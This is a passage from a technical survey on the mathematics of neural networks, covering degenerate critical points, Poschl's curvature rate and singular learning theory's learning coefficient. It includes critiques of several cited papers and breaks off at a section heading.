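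"Order" has a second meaning in this literature. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an interaction of order m is an interaction between two inputs, measured while m other inputs are present. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with absent inputs set to 0, the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is 0 when x₃ is absent and 1 when it is present. A high order therefore refers to a large context of other inputs, not a high derivative. However, if a pair's interaction depends on its context, then three or more inputs interact.

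There is less evidence on how much higher interactions matter in trained networks. They are possible, since two bilinear layers in a row compute a polynomial of degree four, which can contain four-way interactions. The one circuit Erramilli studied in GPT-2 small had a three-way interaction, but in a larger model even the pairwise terms added almost nothing.

### Critical points that appear in pairs

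Higher derivatives also matter at degenerate critical points, where the slope is zero and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. The standard example is f(x) = x³ − t·x, where t is a slowly changing parameter. The slope is 3x² − t. If t is negative, the slope is always positive. If t is positive, the function has a local maximum at −√(t/3) and a local minimum at +√(t/3). At t = 0.03 they lie at −0.1 and +0.1, and the function falls by only 0.004 between them. At t = 0 the two points merge at x = 0, where the second derivative is also zero. This merger is called a fold.

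Non-degenerate critical points can't vanish in this way. Kuehn and Kuntz (2024) prove in *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs* that if a network has one, all networks with nearly the same weights have one nearby. As the weights change, the point moves at a speed proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, so it speeds up without limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero. During training, a peak or trough can therefore appear in or disappear from a region of inputs only through a degenerate point or by crossing the region's edge.

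René Thom and Vladimir Arnold worked out much of the classification of degenerate critical points in the 1960s and 1970s. Near a non-degenerate critical point, a smooth change of coordinates turns the function into a sum of squares with plus and minus signs, so the number of negative eigenvalues describes its shape completely. If one eigenvalue is zero, this works in every other direction, leaving a function of one variable whose lowest-order nonzero derivative determines the type. A function that behaves like x³ is a fold, which can occur in a one-parameter family. One that behaves like x⁴ is a cusp, which requires two parameters, such as s and t in x⁴ − s·x² + t·x. Two zero eigenvalues require at least three parameters. The type doesn't depend on the coordinates, but the sizes of the eigenvalues do.

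A function is also flatter near a degenerate point, and the volume of inputs with nearly the same output measures how flat it is. The table gives the length of the interval on which each function is within ε of its value at x = 0.

| Function | Length | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2ε^(1/2) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| x³ | 2ε^(1/3) | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| x⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The exponent is the same in all smooth coordinates, and multiplying the function by a constant doesn't change it. Singular learning theory uses the same kind of exponent for the volume of weights with low loss.

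The exponent over inputs is less informative than this table suggests. At a non-degenerate minimum with d inputs it is d/2, and each flat direction lowers it. But if the function takes values on both sides of its critical value, as at a saddle, the region also contains a thin layer around a level surface. The exponent at a non-degenerate saddle is 1, the same as at an ordinary point with a nonzero slope. It is also 1 for x₁x₂x₃ on the cube from −1 to 1, where the degeneracy shows up only in a factor involving the logarithm of ε.

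The exponent is also hard to measure. At a non-degenerate minimum of a function of 784 pixels, reducing ε tenfold shrinks the volume by a factor of 10³⁹², so random sampling would never find the region.

### Why degenerate points should be rare

A Morse function is a smooth function with no degenerate critical points. Kuehn and Kuntz cite the theorem that Morse functions are dense, which means that every smooth function has Morse functions arbitrarily close to it. If a typical function has no degenerate critical points, there is little reason to expect them in a trained network.

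The triple product x₁x₂x₃ shows how easily a small change to a function can remove its degenerate critical points. The product's critical points fill the three coordinate axes, and all of them are degenerate. Subtracting 0.01(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) leaves only two critical points, at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The Hessian's eigenvalues at the first are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, and those at the second have the opposite signs, so neither point is degenerate. Adding the same term instead leaves no critical points. In both cases, the third mixed derivative is still 1. A network that had learned the product with small errors would therefore still have the three-way interaction but probably not the degenerate points, so neither should be taken as evidence of the other.

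Kuehn and Kuntz proved how this depends on layer widths in fully connected networks with one output, full-rank weight matrices, and smooth, strictly monotonic activation functions.

| Layer widths, starting from the inputs | Critical points |
|---|---|
| Never increase | None |
| Increase to more than the number of inputs, then decrease | For almost all weights, any that exist are non-degenerate |
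| Decrease and later increase (a bottleneck) | None, non-degenerate or degenerate, depending on the case |

In the first case, the slope is a product of full-rank matrices whose sizes ensure that it is never zero. The network that multiplies two inputs has two hidden units and still has a critical point, because squaring decreases for negative inputs and increases for positive ones. The theorem also excludes ReLU, which isn't smooth, and GELU, which dips slightly before it rises. Kuehn and Kuntz prove similar results for neural ODEs, which replace the layers with a differential equation, and *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) restates both sets of results.

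A network without critical points can't have an isolated peak or trough, which limits the functions it can approximate. Kuehn and Kuntz show that on any region containing a ball of radius 1 around a point y, such a network differs from ‖x − y‖² by at least ½ somewhere in the region.

The argument from typical functions fails when a network's output does not depend on some directions in its input. Suppose the first layer maps 784 pixels to 128 units. Then the image can change in at least 656 independent directions without affecting the output, so any critical point lies in a flat set of critical points, all degenerate. In an example from Kuehn and Kuntz, a small softplus network depends only on y = x₁ + 2x₂. It has a line of degenerate critical points as a function of both inputs, but one non-degenerate maximum, with second derivative −0.5, as a function of y. Degeneracy of this kind shows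 that the network discards information, but it does not describe the function's shape along the directions that affect the output.

A defender of degenerate points can also reply that a function may be nearly degenerate. The function x⁴ + 0.01x² has a non-degenerate minimum at zero, so its volume exponent is exactly ½. The exponent measured between ε = 1 and ε = 0.01, however, is about 0.26, because the quartic term dominates there. It reaches 0.50 only when ε is around 10⁻⁷. This function would look like x⁴ at the precision of most experiments.

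### Symmetry, noise levels and training

Symmetry makes degenerate points easier to produce. If f(x) = f(−x), the slope at zero is always zero, and changing one parameter can take the second derivative through zero there. For example, x⁴ − s·x² has a pitchfork bifurcation, in which the minimum at zero becomes a maximum as s increases through zero, and two new minima move away from it, one on each side.

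The clearest example in machine learning comes from diffusion models. Given a noisy image, the network estimates the direction in which such images become more probable. This direction, combined with a known term, is the downhill slope of a function on the space of noisy images, called the potential. The potential changes as the noise level falls, so the noise level acts as the parameter.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analyzed a dataset of two points, −1 and 1. Let θ be the factor by which noising has shrunk the original data, so that θ = 0 is pure noise and θ = 1 is no noise. The potential is symmetric, so x = 0 is always a critical point. Its second derivative there is positive until θ reaches √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.64, where it is zero. For larger θ, x = 0 is a maximum, and two minima move towards −1 and 1 as θ increases. A sample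 near zero then has to move to one of them.

For larger datasets of centred images with equal norms, Raya and Ambrogioni could calculate only the trace of the Hessian at the origin. The trace changes sign later than the first eigenvalue does, so it puts the first split too late.

To test the theory, they started generation partway through, from plain Gaussian noise, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the face dataset CelebA. As they started later, image quality stayed about the same up to a threshold and then fell sharply, as the theory predicts if samples stay near one point until it becomes unstable. The test is indirect, because the result would be similar if the early steps were unimportant for some other reason. They also plotted slices of a trained face model's potential, which illustrate its change of shape.

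Real datasets are rarely exactly symmetric. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) reports that when the symmetry between two data points is inexact, the second stable point appears at a distance from the first, and that this distance vanishes as the symmetry becomes exact. The polynomial x⁴ − s·x² + 0.008x behaves the same way. Its small linear term breaks the symmetry and turns the pitchfork at s = 0 into a fold at s = 0.06. At s = 0 the polynomial still has a single minimum. At s = 0.06 that minimum is at −0.2, and a degenerate point appears at +0.1, which splits into a maximum and a minimum as s increases further.

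*Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain a failure in diffusion models that reconstruct 3D surfaces from a few hundred measured points. Moving the points slightly along the surface can break the output into hundreds of pieces. The researchers gradually changed the input from one set of 400 points on a sphere to another. With the starting noise fixed, the output jumped from one piece to around 100 over a very small part of that change. Across 100 starting noises, the share of broken outputs rose steadily, which fits a model in which each sample falls into one of two basins.

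Plattner and colleagues then chose one trajectory that ended in a sphere and one that ended in fragments, and calculated the potential along a curve between them. A single well flattened and split in two after about two of the eight denoising steps. They acknowledge that this analysis rests on representative trajectories from the sphere example. The potential along one curve also can't show that the slope is zero in every other direction, as it must be at a critical point.

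*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) provides the closest evidence on changes during training. It studies a recurrent network that stores memories as stable states of its own activity. As the network learned, a pitchfork bifurcation made the zero state unstable and created two new stable states, and a pair of fold bifurcations later created two more. These are changes in the network's internal dynamics, so they don't show that a classifier's input-output function changes in this way.

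A direct test would list the critical points of a trained network's function and check how many are degenerate. Researchers have made such lists for the loss as a function of the weights. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes searches from 500 starting points in a network with two inputs and three hidden units. In one of its two runs, 453 searches reached a critical point, and 420 of these points were distinct. There seems to be no published list of critical points over the inputs of a trained image classifier or language model, and no measurement of the volume exponents either.

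Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, calculated the expected number of critical points for untrained, infinitely wide random networks whose inputs lie on a d-dimensional sphere. The number depends on the factor by which each layer multiplies the average squared slope. If the factor is below 1, the number settles to a constant as the network gets deeper. If it equals 1, the number grows like L^(d/2), where L is the depth. If it is above 1, the number grows exponentially, so with d = 2 and a factor of 1.2, twenty more layers multiply it by about 38. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, but in ReLU simulations the count kept rising as the resolution increased, and Di Lillo conjectures that it may be infinite. Training could change all these numbers.

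### The curvature rate

Instead of choosing an order, one could ask how quickly the derivatives grow from each order to the next. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, proposes this as a measure of a network's sharpness. If Dⁿf is the n-th derivative with respect to the input, the curvature rate is

r = lim sup (1/n) · log ‖Dⁿf‖, as n grows

In practice, Poschl plots log ‖Dⁿf‖ against n for n = 1 to 4, fits a straight line and takes its slope as r. If each derivative is three times as large as the one before, r is log 3, or about 1.1. For sin(ωx), r is log ω, and for a signal whose highest frequency is Ω, it is log Ω. Like the other measures of the input-output function, r doesn't depend on how the weights are written. Multiplying the output by a constant doesn't change r either, but measuring the input in units ten times larger adds log 10, about 2.3.

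For other functions, the paper wrongly states that r = −log R, where R is the radius of convergence, the distance within which the Taylor series around a point reproduces the function. The n-th derivative at zero is n! times the n-th Taylor coefficient, and n! grows faster than any exponential. For 1/(1 − x), the derivatives at zero are 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on, so r is infinite, although R = 1 and −log R = 0. The paper's general formula gives 0, but one of its examples gives infinity. Dividing each derivative by n! before taking the limit would make the formula correct.

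The Gaussian e^(−x²/2) also has an infinite rate, because its derivatives grow roughly like the square root of n!, which is faster than any exponential. Its radius of convergence is infinite as well. The paper gives it a rate of 0, on the mistaken grounds that its derivatives grow more slowly than an exponential.

Poschl reports recovering the radii of convergence of three functions, including 1/(1 − x), to within 1% by fitting orders 1 to 60. The stated formula can't produce this result, because a line fitted to the logarithms of the raw derivatives of 1/(1 − x) has a slope of about 3.3, which would imply a radius of about 0.04 instead of 1. The calculation must have removed the factor of n!.

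Because of the factorial, a fit to a few derivative orders of a network estimates a quantity with no finite limit, and the estimate rises with the highest order used. Poschl found such a rise on Two Moons, a toy problem in which a network separates two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. The table compares Poschl's estimates with the same fit for 1/(1 − x) at zero, using natural logarithms.

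| Highest order in the fit | Rate fitted to 1/(1 − x) | Average rate on Two Moons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.82 | 0.61 |

Poschl attributes the rise to derivative growth that isn't perfectly constant, but n! alone would cause most of the rise. The rate in the last column, computed after dividing each derivative by n!, changes much less.

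### Results on Two Moons and MNIST

The Two Moons networks used tanh units, and Poschl differentiated the loss at test points near the decision boundary. The estimates barely changed when the width of the band around the boundary or the number of random directions sampled varied. Estimates from the largest logit correlated at 0.966 with those from the loss.

On clean data, 40 networks had an average rate of 1.98 and an average test error of 3.4%. The two were not significantly correlated (−0.165). With 30% of the labels wrong, the rate kept rising after epoch 15 although the test error had stopped improving, which Poschl reads as a sign of overfitting. The size of the rise is unclear because the text gives 1.63 to 2.24 and a figure caption gives 1.3 to 1.85.

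Poschl also pooled 120 observations across different levels of label noise and reports that a higher rate goes with a higher test error. But the regression coefficient is −0.285, which means the opposite. Label noise could explain a negative coefficient, because it raises the test error and seems to lower the rate. In the penalty experiment, networks trained without a penalty had an average rate of 1.59 with label noise and 1.98 without it.

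The pattern on MNIST was stronger. Poschl trained convolutional networks with 0%, 20% and 40% wrong labels and fitted the rate over derivative orders 2 to 4. The average rates were about −3.0, −3.9 and −4.5, and their correlation with test error was −0.91. More label noise gave a lower rate, though one might expect memorising wrong labels to make the function sharper. Poschl concludes that the networks trained on noisy labels were too flat and underfitted, and that each task has its own natural rate.

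Both findings have simpler explanations. If the MNIST networks used ReLU units, as networks of this type usually do, their logits are linear near each input. For a confident, correct prediction, the loss is then close to e^(−m), where m is the lead of the correct logit. Its n-th derivative along a direction has size sⁿe^(−m), where s is the slope of m in that direction. The fitted rate is therefore log s, which does not measure bending. A rate of −3 would correspond to a slope of 0.05. Networks trained on wrong labels tend to be less confident, which goes with smaller slopes and lower rates.

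The gap between the two tasks may come partly from the number of inputs. A random unit vector in the space of 784 pixels has a component of only about 1/28 along any given feature. If a function varies along only one direction, each further derivative along a random direction shrinks by another factor of 28, which lowers the rate by 3.3. With two inputs, the rate falls by only about 0.35. If Poschl sampled random directions on MNIST as on Two Moons, this would account for about three of the roughly five units separating the two tasks' rates.

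Poschl's regulariser adds the sizes of the higher derivatives to the training loss. This differs from penalising the rate r, which stays fixed if all the derivatives shrink by the same factor. On Two Moons with 30% label noise, the strongest penalty reduced r from 1.59 to 0.94, and the test error rose only from 32.25% to 32.47%. If the test labels were also 30% wrong, as the figures suggest, even a perfect classifier would have an error of about 30%, so the error had little room to fall.

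On clean MNIST data, Poschl compared the penalty with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Both reached 99.3% accuracy. The calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.0029 with a penalty on orders 1 to 4 and 0.0040 with sharpness-aware minimization. Training with the penalty took 646 seconds instead of 235.

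With 20% wrong labels, the choice of orders mattered more.

| Orders penalised | Strength | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 200 | 95.3% | 0.080 | −2.76 |
| 2 only | 200 | 95.4% | 0.094 | −3.05 |
| 1 to 4 | 200 | 96.1% | 0.213 | −4.62 |
| 1 only | 200 | 89.4% | 0.429 | −5.49 |

Including the slope gave the best calibration on clean data but poor calibration on noisy data. The lowest rate coincided with the worst result, so reducing the rate isn't a good aim in itself, as Poschl also concludes. These experiments come from a single author and cover only a toy problem and handwritten digits, with three seeds per setting in the MNIST comparisons. They support the narrower claim that penalising higher derivatives can smooth a small network with little loss of accuracy.

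### The radius of convergence of a unit

Unlike the curvature rate, the radius of convergence is well defined for smooth networks. For one tanh unit, tanh(wx), it can be worked out by hand. Since tanh is sinh divided by cosh, it becomes infinite where cosh is zero. That never happens for real inputs, but it happens at the imaginary values ±iπ/2. A Taylor series converges up to the nearest point of this kind, including points with imaginary coordinates, so the radius at the unit's centre, x = 0, is

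R = π/(2|w|)

The Taylor series of tanh(wx) about x = 0 has a radius of convergence R of 1.57 for w = 1 and 0.157 for w = 10. About a point at distance c from 0, the radius is √(c² + R²), so it is largest where the unit is saturated. Beyond the radius, adding more derivatives makes the approximation worse. At x = 2 with w = 1, the Taylor approximations about 0 of orders 1, 3, 5 and 7 give 2, −0.67, 3.6 and −3.3, while tanh 2 is 0.96.

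GELU multiplies its input by the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian. That function is finite at every complex input, so the radius of convergence is infinite for every w. The curvature rate defined by Poschl is infinite for both kinds of unit, so it can't distinguish them.

Even when a Taylor series has an infinite radius of convergence, an accurate approximation can take many terms. At an input of 4, GELU is almost exactly 4, but its second-order approximation around zero gives 8.4 and its sixth-order one gives 32. The error shrinks only after many more terms. The radius can also be small when the function bends very little. If a network includes the term 10⁻⁹·tanh(1000x), the radius at zero is at most 0.0016, but removing that term would change the output by at most a billionth.

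## The weight-space account given by singular learning theory

Unlike the measurements described so far, which vary a network's input and hold its weights fixed, singular learning theory varies the weights and holds the data fixed. Sumio Watanabe developed it to describe Bayesian learning in models for which classical statistics gives the wrong answers, and its supporters argue that neural networks are such models. In their view, the shape of the loss around a trained network's weights shows how complex its solution is and, at least in part, how it computes its outputs.

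### Different weights, same function

The function f(x) = abx has two weights, a and b, but its output depends only on their product. The settings (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−1, −6) all compute 6x. The data can therefore determine only one number, ab.

The Fisher information matrix F shows this redundancy. It is the weight-space counterpart of the Fisher metric on inputs. For a small change δ in the weights, ½δᵀFδ approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, averaged over the inputs. If the observed outputs contain noise of variance 1 and x² averages 1, then F = [9 6; 6 4] at (a, b) = (2, 3). Its determinant is zero, and ½δᵀFδ is zero when δ points in the direction (2, −3), which raises a and lowers b.

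A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix F is invertible everywhere. Otherwise it is singular. Neural networks are singular because different weights can give the same output. For example, the output doesn't change if two hidden units are swapped, or if one ReLU layer's weights are doubled and the next layer's are halved.

The best weights of a singular model can also form a shape that isn't smooth. If the correct function is 6x, the best settings of a and b lie on a smooth curve, ab = 6. If the correct function is zero, they lie on the two axes, which cross at the origin, where F is the zero matrix. Watanabe's theory covers crossings of this kind as well as smooth curves.

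### The learning coefficient

Consider a ball of weights around a minimum w* of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of those weights in it whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called local when it refers to one minimum w*. The number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases, so many nearby weights do almost as well as w*. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ as a quantity of information. When m = 1 and the tolerance is already small, specifying a low-loss set of weights takes λ more bits each time the tolerance is halved.

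If the loss is w^(2k), it is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/(2k)), so λ = 1/(2k). If the loss is the sum of the squares of d weights, the low-loss region is a ball of radius ε^(1/2), so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2, as in every regular model with d weights.

For the loss a²b², a setting of the weights a and b is within the tolerance ε when |ab| < √ε. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area of this region is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The power of ε gives λ = ½, and the logarithm, which comes from the extra area where the two axes meet, gives m = 2.

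| Loss near the minimum | λ | m | Factor by which the volume falls when ε goes from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 10 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 3.2 |
| w⁶ | 1/6 | 1 | 2.2 |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 7.1 |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Sum of d squares | d/2 | 1 | 10^d |

Watanabe calculates λ in general using resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry. The theorem gives new coordinates u in which the loss is a product of powers u_j^(2k_j) and the volume element contains factors u_j^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The loss a²b² is already a product, with k = 1 and h = 0 for each weight, so both weights give ½, which makes λ = ½ and m = 2. For a² + b², polar coordinates turn the loss into the square of the radius and add one factor of the radius to the area element, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

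A quadratic approximation to the loss can miss differences in how fast the loss rises away from a minimum. If a network computes w²x or w³x and the correct output is zero, the loss near w = 0 is proportional to w⁴ or w⁶ respectively. The second derivative and the Fisher information are zero at w = 0 in both cases, but the interval where w⁶ is below 10⁻⁶ is 3.2 times as long as the interval where w⁴ is. The standard Laplace approximation replaces the loss with a quadratic and uses the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. Here the determinant is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity.

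Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of the weights don't affect the learning coefficient λ. The rewriting of the product network therefore leaves λ unchanged, even though it raised a second derivative of the loss from 81 to 1296. So the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against measures of sharpness doesn't apply to λ.

Exact values of λ are hard to calculate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for small architectures at points where an earlier formula does not directly apply.

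### Trading accuracy against complexity

In Bayesian learning, the data turn a prior distribution over weights into a posterior distribution. The probability that a region of weights receives depends on the integral of exp(−nLₙ(w)) over it, weighted by the prior, where n is the number of training examples and Lₙ is the training loss. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest free energy receives the most probability. Watanabe's formula for the region around w* is

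free energy ≈ n · Lₙ(w*) + λ log n

with smaller terms left out. The accuracy term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple solution can therefore win when data are scarce and lose when they are plentiful. The table compares two made-up solutions.

| Training examples | Free energy with loss 0.52 and λ = 5 | Free energy with loss 0.50 and λ = 50 |
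|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 555 | 845 |
| 22,500 | 11,750 | 11,751 |
| 100,000 | 52,058 | 50,576 |

Just above 22,500 examples, the posterior shifts from the first solution to the second. The shift is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on the free energy. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with lower λ has higher posterior probability. *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as the quantity that determines which of several equally accurate algorithms has the highest posterior probability.

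The formula also links λ to performance on new examples. The free energy equals the total loss of a Bayesian learner that predicts each example from the ones before it, so going from n to n + 1 examples increases the free energy by the loss on the new example. The λ log n term increases by about λ/n, so the learner's expected loss on a new example exceeds the best achievable by about λ/n. With 10,000 examples, this excess is 0.05 for a regular model with 1,000 weights and 0.005 for a singular model with λ = 50.

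### The estimator and its weaknesses

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by moving a trained network's weights at random and recording how much the loss rises:

1. Start from the trained weights w*, and set β = 1/log n.
2. Define a probability distribution over weights proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). It favours weights with low loss, and the strength γ keeps them close to w*.
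3. Draw samples by stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights down the loss gradient for a random batch of examples, pulls them back towards w* and adds Gaussian noise.
4. Discard the early samples, average the loss over the rest, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply the difference by nβ.

A single weight with loss w^(2k) shows why this works. If γ is zero, the average of nβ·w^(2k) over the distribution is exactly 1/(2k). The estimator therefore gives ½ for w², ¼ for w⁴ and ⅙ for w⁶, whereas a quadratic approximation at w = 0 can't distinguish w⁴ from w⁶.

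With γ above zero, the estimate depends on scale. A direction in which the loss has second derivative μ contributes ½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ). For 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600. With γ = 1, a direction with μ = 0.0002 then contributes about ¼, and a much flatter one contributes almost nothing.

Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without activation functions, can be used to check the estimates because their exact coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues generated up to 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The estimates closely matched the known values, both at the true weights and at weights found by gradient descent. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where no exact value is known, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy.

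The sampler needs careful tuning. If its steps are too small, it doesn't explore far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the run diverge. A very large γ hides the shape of the loss, while a small one may let the sampler find weights with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent cases from the ResNet experiments by hand.

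They recommend checking the step size with the acceptance probability of a related sampler, which should be between 0.9 and 0.95. They advise a larger step if the probability is below this range and a smaller one if it is above. This is backwards, because low acceptance indicates numerical error.

The theory also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the average loss over the whole data distribution. Researchers can't confirm this, and it is unlikely to be true during training. The distribution in step 2 also replaces the ball in the definition with a Gaussian pull, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the two give the same λ under suitable conditions on γ.

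### Stages in small transformers

If the posterior moves abruptly from one solution to another, ordinary training might also pass through distinct stages. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in two small models. One was a language model with two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 3 million weights. The other, with about 50,000 weights, had to predict the next output of a random linear function from examples in its input.

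Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout training, smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. They then checked whether the models' behaviour and internal structure changed between the boundaries.

The language model's curve divided training into five stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow another, and then learned common longer sequences. In the third stage, some attention heads began to attend to the previous token. In the fourth, induction heads formed, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. In the fifth, the model converged. The regression model first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kind of problem it had trained on. Training with other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression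 model, statistics of the weight Hessian didn't show clear boundaries between stages.

Most of the stages coincided with a recognisable change in the model, but the Bayesian formula does not fully explain them. It predicts a move to a more complex solution when the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity, but λ fell in some stages. A solution that is both more accurate and less complex has lower free energy at every sample size, at least to leading order, so the posterior would have favoured it from the start. A fall in λ during training therefore suggests that gradient descent reached a complex solution first and simplified it later.

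### Coefficients for single attention heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied the estimator to parts of the same kind of language model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They measured one attention head by letting only that head's weights vary. They measured its role on a particular kind of text by also computing the loss on that text.

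The heads' curves were similar early in training and later separated. An algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types that Wang and colleagues had assigned based on the heads' behaviour. By the end of training, heads with low coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or bracket matching. Heads with high coefficients had memorised many multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them.

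Two induction heads ended with nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues then removed each head and examined the predictions that worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these predictions involved more punctuation and syntax.

They acknowledge that the true learning coefficients of transformers are unknown, and they trust the ranking of the estimates more than their values. Estimates made on data that differs from the training data are also less certain, because weights trained on mixed text may not be at a minimum of the loss on code, for example. The strongest support for their interpretation therefore comes from the ablation tests, which don't depend on the theory.

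### Responses to changes in the data

Susceptibilities use the same samples to predict how a component would respond to different data. Suppose that the loss L becomes L + hΔ, where Δ is the change in loss from giving some examples more weight. As h increases from zero, the average of any quantity φ over the sampled weights changes at the rate

−nβ · covariance(φ, Δ)

One can calculate this covariance from the samples for the original data, without retraining. For example, φ could be the rise in loss caused by varying one attention head. If φ and the loss on a certain token tend to rise together across the samples, giving that token more weight would lower φ.

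In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) reweight the data one continuation at a time, giving more weight to a token y after a context x. They prove that the resulting susceptibilities are sums over modes, or patterns, in the data distribution, and use this to explain why tokens form clusters when compared by their susceptibilities.

*Patterning* uses the relationship in reverse, to find changes in the data that would produce a desired internal structure. λ is one of the quantities it targets. Both directions rely on a linear approximation for small changes in the data. A large change could move the network to a different solution, outside the region sampled around the current one.

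### How a program's structure affects the loss

The strongest theoretical claim about structure concerns ordinary programs. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules. For each pair of internal state and symbol read, a rule specifies the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine by reading that machine's rules from a tape.

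Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread the rules with some probability. A program then has continuous weights, which are the probabilities of each possible error, and a loss that measures how often its answers are wrong. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of places in the run on input x where a single error of type i would change the answer. The Hessian of a polynomial that they use in place of the loss is

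Hᵢⱼ = 2 · average over x of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x)

The loss has a Hessian of the same rank, so its curvature depends on which errors matter and on which inputs.

They work through a small machine that decides whether a string contains the letter A. It has six rules and 30 possible errors, and they consider six short inputs and two steps of computation. For 24 of the errors, a single occurrence doesn't change any answer, so the loss has no curvature in those directions. Three of the other six change the answer only on the input BA, so their effects on the loss can cancel. This removes two more directions, leaving the loss curved in only four of the 30. Some of these cancellations would need negative error probabilities, so those directions point outside the space of noisy programs.

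Programs that correct their own errors have lower coefficients. If no single error matters, the loss begins with fourth-order terms. Restricted to the 24 harmless errors, the example machine has a coefficient of at most 6, compared with 12 if the loss were curved in all 24 directions. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different coefficients, and the posterior can assign more probability to one of them. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism, and suggest that the internal structure of neural networks may also be visible in the geometry of their loss.

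The geometry also depends on how the program is run. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up its result instead of computing it. Errors in the skipped part would then have no effect, so the loss would not reflect that part's structure. They conclude that structure belongs to the process of running a program and not to its rules alone. Neural networks have a fixed way of running, so this objection is weaker for them, but it remains a hypothesis that the account carries over from Turing machines to neural networks.

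### When degeneracy gets in the way

Degeneracy also makes it harder to understand a network by reading its weights. Suppose that two hidden units have the same activation on every input, and that their correct total contribution is twice that activation. Outgoing weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98) all give the same output. A reader of the last pair might infer that two strong mechanisms oppose each other, when there is only one weak mechanism.

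To avoid this, an interpreter would first find the directions in which the weights can change freely, then choose coordinates that leave them out. The learning coefficient λ helps only a little with this. For the two units, the loss is proportional to (c₁ + c₂ − 2)², where c₁ and c₂ are the outgoing weights, so λ = ½. An interpreter can infer from this value that the data impose one constraint, but not that the constraint is on the sum of the weights. In their example, Murfet and Troiani go further by calculating the flat directions and connecting each one to the rules.

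### Gradient descent instead of a posterior

The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning, but people train networks with gradient descent, which follows one path from one starting point. Lau and colleagues accept that the role of λ in a network's inductive bias is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, but suspect it also applies to gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on small autoencoders in which both kinds of learning jumped between the same sorts of solution, and the estimated λ jumped at the same time. The ResNet experiments are also consistent with λ playing this role in gradient descent, since training settings known to improve generalisation lowered λ.

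However, gradient descent can approach flat regions for other reasons. With the loss w², following the gradient continuously from w = 1 to w = 0.1 takes about 1.2 units of time. With w⁴ it takes about 12, because the gradient nearly vanishes close to the minimum. A network may therefore stay near a degenerate solution for a long time because it moves slowly there, regardless of the volume the solution occupies. This could produce the plateaus that separate stages without any trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Running a Bayesian sampler and gradient descent on the same small problem, as in the autoencoder experiment, can help separate the two explanations.

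### Whether counting volume is enough

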